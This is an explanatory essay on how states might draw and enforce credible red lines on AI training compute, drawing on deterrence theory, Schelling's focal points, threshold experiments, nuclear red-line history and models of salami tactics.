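# Drawing Credible Red Lines Around AI Computing

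## What a red line is and what computing it would cover

In international politics, a red line is a limit that one state sets for another and backs with a threat to respond if the other crosses it. Familiar examples concern territory and weapons. Since 2023, several writers have proposed similar limits on the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Building the most capable AI systems takes very large amounts of computing, so these proposals often focus on data centers, the buildings that house the computers.

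The practice of drawing red lines is older than the phrase, which Wittner traces to about the 1970s in *World powers like to talk about their 'red lines'*. Wittner describes a red line as an implicit threat. People disagree about how explicit the threat should be, but the other side needs at least a rough idea of what would trigger it.

### Deterrence and compellence

A red line is one part of deterrence, which means dissuading someone from an act by threatening a penalty for it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, describes the other parts. The deterrer is the state that draws the line and makes the threat, and the challenger is the state whose conduct the deterrer wants to limit. The threat is a commitment to impose the penalty, and it deters only if the challenger believes that the deterrer can carry it out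 and is willing to bear the consequences. In MIRI's example, the United States is the deterrer, China is the challenger, and the line is the start of a large-scale attack on Taiwan, although the United States has never said exactly what it would do.

In that example, the line and the feared act are nearly the same thing, but a red line for AI has to be drawn at an earlier step. A deterrer fears a system powerful enough to overturn the balance of power or escape human control, and a threat may be useless by the time such a system exists. A good part of the difficulty is choosing which earlier step to use.

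A state deters a rival by denial when it convinces the rival that the act will fail, for example by threatening to wreck the data center where the rival is training a forbidden model. It deters by punishment when it threatens to hurt the rival in return for the act, for example with trade sanctions or strikes on something else the rival values.

Deterrence also differs from a second kind of coercion, which the economist Thomas Schelling named compellence in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, goes back to Schelling's definitions. Deterrence is a threat to keep an adversary from starting something. Compellence is "a threat intended to make an adversary do something", which includes stopping what it has already begun. With deterrence the punishment follows the act; with compellence it usually goes on until the target gives way. The record of compellence is poor.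 Biddle cites a review of five empirical studies by the political scientist Alexander Downes, who concluded that it succeeds only about 35 percent of the time. (A matching figure for deterrence would be hard to produce, since deterrence that works leaves no event to count.)

A red line on AI can either deter or compel, depending on what the challenger is already doing. A threat against training models above a certain size is deterrence if no company in the rival state has yet trained one. If three companies already have, the threat is compellence, because it demands that they stop. AI companies build larger systems every year, so a government that sets out to deter may have to compel instead if it takes two years to settle on a line.

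Schelling distinguished both from brute force, which takes or destroys something without needing a decision from the other side. Bombing a data center is brute force, while threatening to bomb it is coercion, which succeeds only if the bombing never happens.

### How developers build a model, and with what

The AI models at issue are very large collections of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers set these numbers by training the model. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and after each batch of predictions the training software adjusts every parameter slightly to make the right answer more likely. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as math or programming problems, and the software scores the attempts and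 adjusts the parameters to favor those that scored well. After training, people use the model, and every answer it produces takes more computing.

The balance among these stages is shifting. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after pretraining and from letting models use more computing while they generate an answer, although extra pretraining still helps. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that leading companies would move computing away from pretraining and serving outside customers, and toward later training, producing artificial training data and their own research.

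Companies can make these shifts because the same equipment serves every stage. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, describes data centers full of specialized chips that "train, enhance, and deploy" advanced models. Training a model and running it also involve similar arithmetic. *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind the research group Epoch AI's database of AI models, puts one pass through a model at about two operations per connection. A training pass takes about three times as many, because the software must also work backward through the model to find how to change each parameter. Some chips suit one job better than another, but a company can use the same hall of chips to answer customers' questions in the morning and train a new model at night, and the building will look the same from outside.

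### Counting the computing

The unit for all this is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation (strictly, a floating-point operation). Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training a model. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* ties the usual measure to the final version of the system, which leaves out experiments and abandoned attempts. When the details of a model are secret, the practical way to estimate the total is from the hardware:

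training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × time

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues multiply the same factors and call the third the utilization rate. The calculation includes it because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI puts typical utilization in large training runs at 30 to 50 percent.

Take a cluster, meaning a group of AI chips linked closely enough to work on one job, with 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second. That is about the speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip that companies installed in great numbers in 2023 and 2024. At 40 percent utilization the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second. Dividing 10^26 by that figure gives 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The same arithmetic for smaller clusters and other rates of utilization gives these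 times to reach 10^26 FLOP:

| Chips | At 30% utilization | At 40% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 39 days | 29 days | 23 days |
| 50,000 | 77 days | 58 days | 46 days |
| 10,000 | 386 days | 289 days | 231 days |

A developer with a tenth of the chips can reach the same total by running them ten times as long. An observer who knew the exact number of chips and starting date, but not the utilization, could still be off by more than two weeks in estimating when the largest of these clusters passed 10^26.

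Epoch AI estimates the computing used to train ImageGPT, an OpenAI model from 2020. The largest version took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one Nvidia V100, an older chip with an eighth of the speed assumed above. At 30 percent utilization, that is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP, and 10^26 FLOP is about 12,000 times as much.

A second method estimates training compute from the model instead of the machines. For the common type of language model, training compute is about 6 × the number of parameters × the number of text fragments in the training data × the number of passes through that data. A model with a trillion parameters would reach 10^26 FLOP after a single pass through about 17 trillion fragments. Epoch AI prefers this method when it has the figures, because it doesn't require guessing utilization, but a foreign government will seldom have them.

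The total number of operations depends on counting conventions that a red line would have to specify. Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition as one combined step. Epoch AI counts this step as two operations, and counting it as one would halve the total. Epoch AI also doesn't adjust for precision, so an operation on short, rough numbers counts the same as one on long, exact numbers.

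### Proposals to back a limit with force

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the best-known early proposal in a March 2023 TIME magazine article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*. He believes that AI smarter than people would probably kill everyone, and he called for governments to shut down all large clusters and all large training runs. They would cap the computing that anyone may use to train a system, then lower the cap over the years as algorithms became more efficient. They would also track every sale of graphics processing units (GPUs), the usual AI chips. Militaries would get no exemption. If a country outside the agreement were building a cluster, the member countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

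The ban also binds those who enforce it, and force is its last resort. Much of the scheme is compellence, since companies would have to switch off machines they are already running, and more of them each time the cap is lowered. The trigger for an airstrike, however, is the construction of a physical cluster.

Two years later, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed an approach that needs no treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argued that the great powers are already close to a standoff like that of nuclear deterrence, in which neither side dares to seek a monopoly because the other would respond. They named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. As Delaney restates the reasoning in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a state that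 sees a rival approaching superintelligence, a system better than people in every strategically important domain, will fear for its own survival and use force to prevent it. The state would start with covert sabotage and open cyberattacks, then move to physical strikes on data centers and power supplies, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. In this account, each state is both deterrer and challenger, and neither makes a bid for dominance because it knows the other would sabotage the attempt before it succeeded.

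*Superintelligence Strategy* does not define exactly what would trigger an attack, though Hendrycks later gave the example of AI systems that carry out AI research with no people involved. MIRI also has doubts about the threat itself. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so sabotage may set them back only a few weeks. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. MIRI's essay also draws on tabletop exercises in which players acting for the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides slowed down, but neither stopped. The evidence is thin, as MIRI concedes, but if it is right, denial alone will not deter a state that expects its project to bring lasting dominance. The state trying to deter it is then pushed toward punishment, which carries a greater risk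 of war.

In August 2026 Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, brought the idea into Washington's mainstream policy debate with CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). Stokes uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks. The press coverage was alarming. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes passages on how a state that had fallen behind might sabotage the leading state's systems through infiltration or cyberattack, and on bombing data centers with conventional weapons.

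Stokes's recommendations are more cautious than the headlines. Stokes wants the US government to run a scenario exercise on "when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, build a technically sophisticated way of tracking what goes into AGI and how well leading systems perform, and open diplomatic channels with China on the subject. The exercise would have to work out where a red line might go. The French technology site Developpez.com, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes Stokes as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to end in war. Stokes's aim also differs from Yudkowsky's, since an American government that acted to stop China from getting AGI first might be building it at home.

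### Why this activity resists a line

Unlike an army crossing a border, a training run does nothing new when it passes 10^26 FLOP. The chips perform the same operations as on the previous day, and the model is very slightly better. Any particular total also soon becomes unremarkable. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first model above 10^26 was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, and an extrapolation of the trend gave about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. States have long known how to exploit gradual change. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, an MIT dissertation with case studies of the Berlin blockade and the Cuban missile crisis, describes governments that looked for gray areas in a rival's red lines and took as much as they could without openly crossing them.

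Most of those who would cross a red line on computing are companies with ordinary reasons for doing so. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts this year's spending on computing clusters by the biggest American technology companies at about $670 billion, or about 2 percent of US GDP, and worldwide spending on data centers at almost $1 trillion. A uranium enrichment plant has few customers, and inspectors can ask what it is for. If they asked the same about a large data center, its operator could give an innocent explanation, which would usually be true. Threatening large data centers in general would threaten a large part of a rival's economy, so the rival would have every reason to resist, and other countries would have little reason to support the threat.

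Outsiders also see very little of what goes on inside. Even for models that companies have announced, Epoch AI's estimates of training compute have wide 90 percent ranges. These run from a factor of 3 either way, when the developer has disclosed the details, to a factor of 31, when the estimate rests on plausible guesses about chips and time. The estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, is in the least certain class because it relies on secondhand reports. In that class, an estimate of 10^26 has a range of about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), predicts that China will gather its chips into clusters of 100,000 or more and hide both its strengths and its weaknesses to keep the United States guessing.

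Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hoped that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI replies that this argument is circular, because a state needs inspections to know whether anyone has crossed the red line, and it cannot credibly threaten to punish a crossing it cannot detect.

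## What a threshold needs before it can deter

For a threshold to deter, the deterrer must be able to detect a crossing, and the challenger must recognize the limit, expect a response to any crossing, and have no other route to the same goal. Strategists worked out these requirements for limited war and nuclear programs long before anyone applied them to data centers.

### Limits that stand out

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) asked how enemies who cannot negotiate still manage to settle on limits. He began with people who want the same thing. A man loses his wife in a department store, and they have no plan for where to meet. He can't just guess where she will go, because she will go where she expects him to go, and that depends on what she thinks he expects of her. They can't settle this by reasoning alone. They need what Schelling called a focal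 point, a place so obvious that each is sure the other will also find it obvious.

He tried such puzzles on an admittedly unscientific sample. When people had to match a partner's choice of heads or tails, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. When they had to meet someone in New York without agreeing on a place or time, most picked the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all picked noon. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who went to the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one. Prominence helps make a landmark a good meeting point, but it may matter more that there is only one.

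In another puzzle, the players had conflicting interests. Two commanders each want as much of a map as possible without a battle, and each must choose a line for their troops without talking to the other. A clash is inevitable if the lines overlap or leave a gap. Most players on both sides drew their line exactly along the river. The other 15 drew 14 different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairings among them matched. The river didn't divide the land fairly, and a road might have worked as well, but the map had several roads and only one river.

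Schelling saw the same pattern in real wars. Neither side used poison gas on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War, under a largely unspoken understanding. Rules allowing gas only against soldiers, only in defense or only after a warning were also possible, and some might have been more impartial. But "no gas" was the only rule each side could expect the other to reach independently. In Korea the United States used no atomic weapons, and Schelling thought a limit on their size or targets would have been much harder to hold. The United States gave the French in Indochina equipment but not people, since a government that sends some troops cannot easily show how many more it will send.

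Schelling returned to these cases in a passage of *Arms and Influence* that Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints. He asks why a rule that permitted ten nuclear weapons should not permit eleven, twenty, or a hundred. The Yalu River was doubly distinctive as a limit because it was both a river and the border between North Korea and Manchuria. A parallel of latitude has no physical existence, but it can serve as a limit because it is "on everybody's map."

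Schelling concluded that a tacit limit has to differ in kind from the alternatives and "cannot simply be a matter of degree." That is a problem for a line at 10^26 FLOP. People do tend to converge on round numbers. When Schelling asked 41 people to name the same amount of money as one another, 12 chose $1,000,000 and only three chose anything other than a power of ten. So 10^26 is a better candidate than 7 × 10^25. But 10^25 and 10^27 are just as round, so a deterrer cannot rely on roundness alone to single out 10^26.

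A distinctive limit is also useful because a government sometimes has to make concessions or retreat. Schelling argued that a negotiator who drops from 60 percent to 50 can plausibly stop there, but one who drops to 49 looks ready to keep dropping. Similarly, troops who retreat to a river can expect the enemy to believe that they will hold their position there. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, gives an extreme case: if the United States let the Soviet Union have California, nobody would believe a promise to stop it at the Mississippi.

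This theory also has limits. Both sides in Korea wanted to keep the war from growing, whereas the challenger in an AI standoff wants what lies beyond the line. The two governments share only a wish to avoid the strike and whatever would follow it. A focal point can help them agree on where the danger begins, but it can't make the challenger value safety more than what it would gain by crossing. Schelling also declined to estimate how often tacit limits succeed. Even a rule as simple as "no gas" failed in 1915, when the German army used gas at Ypres.

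### Knowing that the other side sees it

A limit works only if it is common knowledge, meaning that each side knows it, knows that the other knows it, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Suppose the deterrer's intelligence service decides privately that a training run above 10^27 FLOP is intolerable. A challenger who has never heard of the limit can't be deterred by it. If the challenger learns of it from a spy, the limit deters only slightly better, because the deterrer doesn't know that the challenger knows. The deterrer may hesitate to strike for fear that it would look like an unprovoked attack, and a challenger who foresees this hesitation will discount the threat.

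A deterrer can create some of this knowledge by speaking first. In one of Schelling's games, two players had to choose the same letter, though each letter paid them differently. One player proposed the letter R, and the referee then cut off all communication. Of the 9 players who had only heard the proposal, 8 chose R, the only letter anyone had suggested. Schelling thought that even a rejected proposal might prevail if nobody made a rival one, because the rejection proves that the other side heard it. An outsider can also make the suggestion. In a dispute over $16 of lost money, a mediator suggested $11 for the owner and a $5 reward for the finder. All 15 players, in both roles, made claims that matched this split.

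A government that dislikes the obvious limit can try to make it less obvious. Schelling asked players with incomes of $100 and $150 to split a $25 tax without talking, and most divided it in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most fell back on an equal split. He advised negotiators who disliked an obvious outcome to introduce more definitions and add noise. A challenger could dispute many definitions in a limit on training compute, such as whether a combined multiplication and addition counts as one operation or two.

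### Experiments with known and uncertain thresholds

Schelling's puzzles tested whether people could find the same point. Economists who study climate negotiations have since tested what groups do when a dangerous threshold exists but its location is unclear. Each player has some money and can spend part of it on imaginary emissions cuts. If the group's total spending falls short of the threshold, everyone loses a large sum in a catastrophe.

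Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, compared groups that knew the threshold with groups that did not. Fear of a known threshold made cooperation almost certain, even when players were unsure how much they would lose in a catastrophe, but not when they were unsure where the threshold was. Similarly, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015), in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, found that every group succeeded when it knew the exact threshold and that groups generally did worse under uncertainty.

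Suppose ten players can buy units of protection at $1 each, and every player loses $20 if the group buys fewer than 100 units (these numbers are illustrative and do not come from the experiments). A player who expects the other nine to buy 10 units each should also buy 10, because buying only 9 would save $1 but lose $20.

Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 80 to 120, with equal probability. The group needs 120 units to be safe, or 12 from each player. Someone who holds back one unit still saves $1, but raises the chance of catastrophe by only 1 in 40, which costs that player 50 cents on average. The group's average loss is $5, but the other players bear nine-tenths of it. Every player has the same reason to hold back, so cooperation breaks down.

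A player has reason to buy the last unit only if

loss to that player ÷ width of the uncertain range > cost of one unit

In the example, the range has to be narrower than 20 units. Uncertainty about the size of the loss does no harm as long as the average stays at $20. Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether such a dividing line exists in practice in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. The theory predicted success when uncertainty about the threshold was small and failure when it was large, and laboratory behavior was highly sensitive to uncertainty near the dividing line.

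In the climate game, when the threshold is known and the stakes are high enough, "nature herself enforces an agreement," as Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*. Deterrence lacks this automatic enforcement because a deterrer weighs the consequences of a strike before carrying it out. Even a perfectly clear red line won't deter a challenger who expects the deterrer to back down. The players in the climate game also all want to stay on the safe side of the threshold, which a challenger may not.

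The experiments fit one AI case fairly well, though. If a deterrer sets a limit on a rival country's total computing, each company there gains from its own expansion, while the whole country would suffer the retaliation. The companies, or their government, can divide up the allowance if they know the limit, but if it is vague, each company can tell itself that its next data center adds almost nothing to the risk.

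With a single challenger, some vagueness about where the line lies might even help the deterrer, but too much weakens deterrence. Suppose the challenger would lose 50 times as much from retaliation as it would gain from one more step. It should then refuse any step that adds more than a 2 percent chance of retaliation. If the line could lie anywhere in a range of 20 steps, the first step into that range adds a 5 percent chance, so a cautious challenger stops at the near edge, short of where the line probably is. If the range is 200 steps wide, the first step adds half a percent, and the challenger goes ahead.

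Even a threshold whose location is uncertain may be better than none. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews the experiments, reports that coordination collapses under this uncertainty, but that players still cooperate more than they do without a threshold.

### Four weaknesses and four nuclear lines

Laboratory players cannot look for a way around the threshold. Governments can, and the political scientist Dan Altman built a theory on their efforts to do so in the dissertation *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*. Altman and Nicholas Miller later applied the theory to nuclear programs. It gives four tests:

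- A line is arbitrary if nothing sets it apart from the possible lines on either side of it.
- It is imprecise if the two sides can disagree about what counts as crossing.
- It is unverifiable if the deterrer cannot tell whether the challenger has crossed.
- It is incomplete if the challenger can get what it wants without crossing.

The main statistical support comes from data on land grabs. According to the dissertation, two-thirds of those since 1918 targeted a gray area, either an ambiguous stretch of border or an island awkwardly placed between two countries, and these were less likely to provoke a war. That fits the theory, but places with unclear ownership also tend to be remote and thinly defended, which would make them tempting anyway.

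Past nuclear red lines illustrate each weakness. In September 1984 President Ronald Reagan warned Pakistan's ruler, General Zia ul-Haq, not to enrich uranium above 5 percent. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7 percent in natural uranium. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5 percent, so Reagan's limit had a rationale. But centrifuges work the same way just above 5 percent as just below it, and a government that would not break with an ally over 5 percent had no better reason to do so over 6 or 7. Pakistan exceeded the limit within a few years, and American aid continued until 1990.

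The choice of number may only partly explain this failure. The United States needed Pakistan as a supply route to the Afghans fighting the Soviet army, and might have let Zia exceed a better-chosen limit too. The limit was also hard to verify, as well as arbitrary, because Pakistan kept inspectors out of its enrichment plant at Kahuta.

A ban on a "nuclear weapons program" avoids arbitrary numbers but is imprecise. In 2007 American intelligence agencies announced that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in 2003, although it was openly enriching uranium. The agencies had to explain in a footnote that by "program" they meant weapons design and secret enrichment, not the declared enrichment that worried many readers. Hymans and Gratias describe a similar dispute about where to draw the line for Iran. President Barack Obama drew it at a weapon, while the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin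 Netanyahu, drew it at a weapons *capability*. They read Netanyahu as treating a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, roughly the amount needed for one bomb, as practically the same as a bomb.

A vague threshold can appeal to a deterring government because it lets the government decide later that no one has crossed it. The challenger can see this too. *The Art of Commitment* warns that deterrence usually fails because someone spots an option that the deterring government has neglected to give up, and an excuse for doing nothing is one such option.

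Weapons design is a more definite activity, but it needs little more than computers and skilled people, and inspectors can't search every office. *Blocking the Breakout* (2024), from JINSA, a Washington group that favors a hard line on Iran, describes one case that was discovered. In June 2024 American and Israeli officials disclosed that Iran was running computer models relevant to a nuclear weapon, including simulations of implosion and explosive yield. American officials reportedly sent Iran a private warning. Design work can therefore sometimes be detected, but a government that relies on such discoveries to deter it can't know how much it has missed.

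A nuclear test is close to the opposite case. It is unmistakably different from anything short of a test, and seismic stations around the world can detect it. But a state can build a bomb without one. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design, and South Africa built six devices without a nuclear test. Pakistan could probably have assembled a weapon by the late 1980s but did not test until 1998. A ban on testing therefore does not stop a country from getting the bomb, though it may be worth having for other reasons.

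Most of these lines have more than one weakness. The verdicts in this table are rough, since each weakness comes in degrees:

| Line | Arbitrary? | Imprecise? | Unverifiable? | Incomplete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment above 5% (Pakistan) | Yes | No | Largely, without inspectors | Partly: plutonium is another route |
| A "nuclear weapons program" | No | Yes | Partly | No, if read broadly |
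| Weapons design work | No | Partly | Yes | Partly: a state can obtain a design from abroad |
| A nuclear test | No | No | Mostly not | Yes |
| Enrichment to 90% (Iran) | Less than other percentages | No | Not while inspectors have access | Partly: secret plants, plutonium |

### Why 90 percent, and what happened to it

Miller and Eric Brewer, a nonproliferation specialist, preferred 90 percent enrichment as the line for Iran, and the table shows its advantages. Physically, the number is nearly as arbitrary as Reagan's, because the Hiroshima bomb used uranium enriched to an average of about 80 percent. But governments and newspapers have called 90 percent "weapons-grade" for decades, so it has the kind of prominence that Schelling found in a parallel of latitude. Uranium enriched to that level also has few civilian uses, and inspectors can measure enrichment by taking samples. They need access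 to do this, so a deterrer also has to decide what to do if the challenger shuts them out.

The Carnegie Endowment (2012) objected that by singling out enrichment above 90 percent, the Obama administration gave the impression that it would tolerate work on weapon design, testing and production. Every red line has this side effect to some degree, because a threat against one act implies some tolerance of the acts just short of it. In *Red Lines and Green Lights*, Lebovic (2016) argues more broadly that efforts to stop Iran from getting a bomb focused too much on setting a red line. He thinks governments prefer tangible indicators and neglect the other side's goals, which determine what those indicators mean.

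The 90 percent line also comes very late. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in units of separative work:

work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

P, W and F are the masses of the product, the waste and the feed, and p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. A plant that starts with natural uranium and leaves 0.3 percent in the waste needs about 193 units of work for each kilogram at 90 percent. The early percentages account for most of it:

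| Enrichment reached | Share of the work toward 90% already done | Units still needed per kilogram at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71% | 56 |
| 20% | 90% | 18 |
| 60% | 98% | 4.5 |

A country with a stock of 60 percent uranium therefore has a short breakout time, meaning the time needed to get from permitted activity to the forbidden result. Iran moved into this position after it began enriching to 60 percent in 2021. In early 2023 inspectors found particles at 83.7 percent, which Iran attributed to an unintended fluctuation. JINSA notes that by 2024 Congress was hearing that Iran could assemble a usable weapon within "several months" of deciding to. By June 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms at 60 percent, enough for several bombs if enriched a little further.

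That month Israel, and then the United States, bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Inspectors had not reported any production of 90 percent uranium. The line hadn't stopped Iran from doing nearly all the work it was supposed to prevent, and Iran's enemies eventually decided not to wait for the last step. One could still argue that the line held, since Iran stayed below it for four years while it had the means to cross.

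A threat to punish a crossing works only if the challenger believes that staying below the line will keep it safe. Neither Israel nor the United States had promised to hold off until Iran reached 90 percent enrichment, so neither broke its word by attacking. Even so, another government facing a red line might conclude from Iran's experience that stopping just below it is the worst option, because it could be punished without having gained the weapon.

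### No route around the line

MIRI's essay on deterrence lists seven conditions for success, and the first is that the challenger can't commit the unwanted act without crossing the red line. This is a strict form of the test for incompleteness, but it doesn't require that everyone who crosses the line be heading for the forbidden result. A proposed line fails if there is even one way to reach that result without crossing it. A ban on nuclear testing fails as a line against nuclear weapons because the bomb dropped on Hiroshima used a design that had never been tested.

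A deterrer can nearly always meet this condition by drawing the line earlier. A ban on all uranium enrichment leaves fewer routes open than a ban on enrichment to 90 percent, and a ban on large data centers leaves fewer open than a ban on a particular kind of AI. But an earlier line also restricts more people with innocent purposes, and their governments will resist it harder.

A line can also pass this test and still come too late. MIRI makes this criticism of Hendrycks's example, AI research with no people involved. Even if every path to superintelligence ran through that stage, the step from permitted work, such as AI systems writing ordinary software, to a decisive advantage might be very short. The deterrer needs

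breakout time > time to detect the crossing + time to decide + time to act

Hendrycks expects the process to take months, while others think it could happen too fast for any response. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing in data centers, and accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of AI.

Unlike a limit on uranium, a limit on computing can also become easier to avoid over time. The amount of uranium-235 in a bomb of a given design stays the same, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training compute. Even if no dangerous project could avoid crossing a limit when a government announced it, one may be able to stay under the same limit a few years later.

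## How small steps wear a line away

A challenger can advance past a red line in steps, each too small to justify the threatened response, until the deterrer has little left to protect. This is called salami tactics.

Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, traces the phrase at least as far back as Mátyás Rákosi, who led Hungary's Communists in the late 1940s. Rákosi claimed to have beaten his domestic rivals by getting them to abandon larger and larger parts of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami." The Smallholders, a center-right party, pushed out their right wing after the Communists called it fascist, then their center, until only members willing to work with the Communists remained. (One of Rákosi's opponents, Zoltán Pfeiffer, may have coined the phrase.)

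Schelling applied the idea to the Cold War in *The Art of Commitment*, where he credits its invention to a child. In his example, a child told not to go in the water sits on the bank and puts bare feet in, which doesn't yet count as going in. The child then stands up, with no more of the body under water than before, and starts to wade. Soon the child is swimming, and the parents are shouting not to go out of sight.

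The tactic works because every commitment has a threshold below which nobody expects it to be enforced. In Schelling's example, no country goes to war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. Since nobody knows exactly where this threshold lies, the challenger can probe for it. It stops a convoy or flies over a border, and if the deterrer objects, it blames a junior officer. If nobody objects, it repeats the move on a larger scale, with the earlier intrusion as a precedent. The deterrer then compares the next step with the new position instead of the original line, so that step looks small too. Maass quotes the theorists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who wrote that the "former defender is now the potential challenger," because the challenger already holds what it took and the deterrer must start a confrontation to get it back.

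In his lecture notes *National Security Strategy* (2014), Slantchev imagines the process in Cold War Berlin. The Soviet Union sends military advisers to East Germany, then tank brigades for training. After some incidents along the edge of West Berlin, it sends a division to keep things calm. It closes the road to the city, citing its sovereign rights, and when West Berlin runs short of supplies, the East Germans offer to provide them. After each step Slantchev asks whether this is an invasion, and each time the Soviets have a plausible reason to say no.

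### A worked model of delay

Suppose that a challenger's project would cost the deterrer 100 if it succeeded completely. The challenger gets there in 20 equal steps, so each step costs the deterrer 5. The deterrer can end the project whenever it likes, at a cost to itself of 30, but it can't undo the steps already taken. (These numbers are illustrative.) Enforcement pays as long as

100 − 5 × steps taken > 30

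| Steps taken | Loss already suffered | Loss that enforcement would prevent | Net gain from enforcing now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 70 |
| 5 | 25 | 75 | 45 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| 13 | 65 | 35 | 5 |
| 14 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| 17 | 85 | 15 | −15 |

A deterrer that looks only at the next step will never act, because it would lose 30 to prevent a loss of 5. If it looks at the whole project, it should act at once and save 70. Each step of waiting reduces that saving by 5, so after step 14 the deterrer no longer has a reason to stop the challenger's remaining six steps.

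A deterrer that understands all this may still wait, because it doesn't know whether the challenger will continue. Suppose it believes that after each step there is a one in five chance that the challenger will stop for good. It then expects about four more steps, a loss of 20, which is less than it would lose by enforcing. Waiting looks better whenever that chance is above about one in seven. The same reasoning applies after each further step, so a deterrer that never revises its estimate will wait until step 14. It should revise the estimate, because a challenger with a one in five chance of stopping after each step would get that far only about 4 percent of the time. Governments also have a reason to delay because those in office bear the losses from enforcement now, while their successors will bear much of the loss from waiting.

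The deterrer also has to know how far the challenger has got. Its last chance to gain by enforcing comes right after step 13. Suppose its estimate can be wrong by three steps either way. If the deterrer waits until the estimate reaches 13, the challenger may already have finished step 16, and the deterrer would lose 30 by enforcing to prevent a loss of 20. To be sure of acting in time, it must act when its estimate reaches 10. But the challenger may have taken only seven steps by then, and the deterrer would have to defend a harsh response to a project about a third complete.

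The challenger could take four steps of 25 instead of 20 smaller ones, and each would still harm the deterrer less than enforcement would. It could also combine small steps with a sudden large one. After ten small steps, it could take the next four overnight and pass the point at which the deterrer has a reason to respond.

### If enforcement only delays, or the danger comes late

In the model, enforcement ends the project, but MIRI expects sabotage only to slow an AI project down. If the delay prevents half of the remaining loss, perhaps because the deterrer uses the time to prepare, the last step after which enforcement is still worthwhile is step 7 instead of step 13. If the delay prevents 30 percent of the loss or less, enforcement isn't worthwhile even before the first step.

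Maass builds this uncertainty into a formal model, in which the rival accepts a challenger's gain when

cost of retaliation > chance that it reverses the gain × (loss from this step + expected later losses)

With the numbers above, a rival certain of success would retaliate only if it expected more than five further steps. If it had even odds of success, it would have to expect more than eleven. Retaliation might win back the latest step in Maass's model but not in the simpler one. In both models, the decision depends heavily on what the deterrer expects to come next.

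Equal steps may be the least realistic assumption for AI, since a deterrer may fear the finished system far more than any step toward it. Suppose the deterrer loses 2 from each of the first 15 steps and 14 from each of the last five, which again adds up to 100. Enforcement is now worthwhile until after step 17. But waiting is more tempting because each early step does so little harm, and mistakes are more serious. If estimates can be off by three steps, a challenger thought to be at step 17 may already have finished.

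Reputation gives the deterrer another reason to act, because enforcing this line may make its other threats more believable. If that benefit is worth 10, enforcement stops being worthwhile only after step 15. If it is worth more than 30, enforcement is worthwhile at any stage. Schelling thought a deterrer could lose reputation even when its commitment was vague. The United States had no clear obligation to stop the Berlin Wall, but some people had expected it to act, and it had to argue afterward that the Soviets had taken nothing that was rightfully American. Small steps weaken this incentive too, because a deterrer loses little reputation by ignoring an incident that hardly anyone regards as a breach.

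### When the tactic succeeds

Maass identifies five conditions that make salami tactics attractive: retaliating would hurt the rival, retaliating would be unlikely to reverse the gain, the challenger gives up little by taking the step, the rival has little fear that more steps will follow, and the challenger expects success to make further steps possible.

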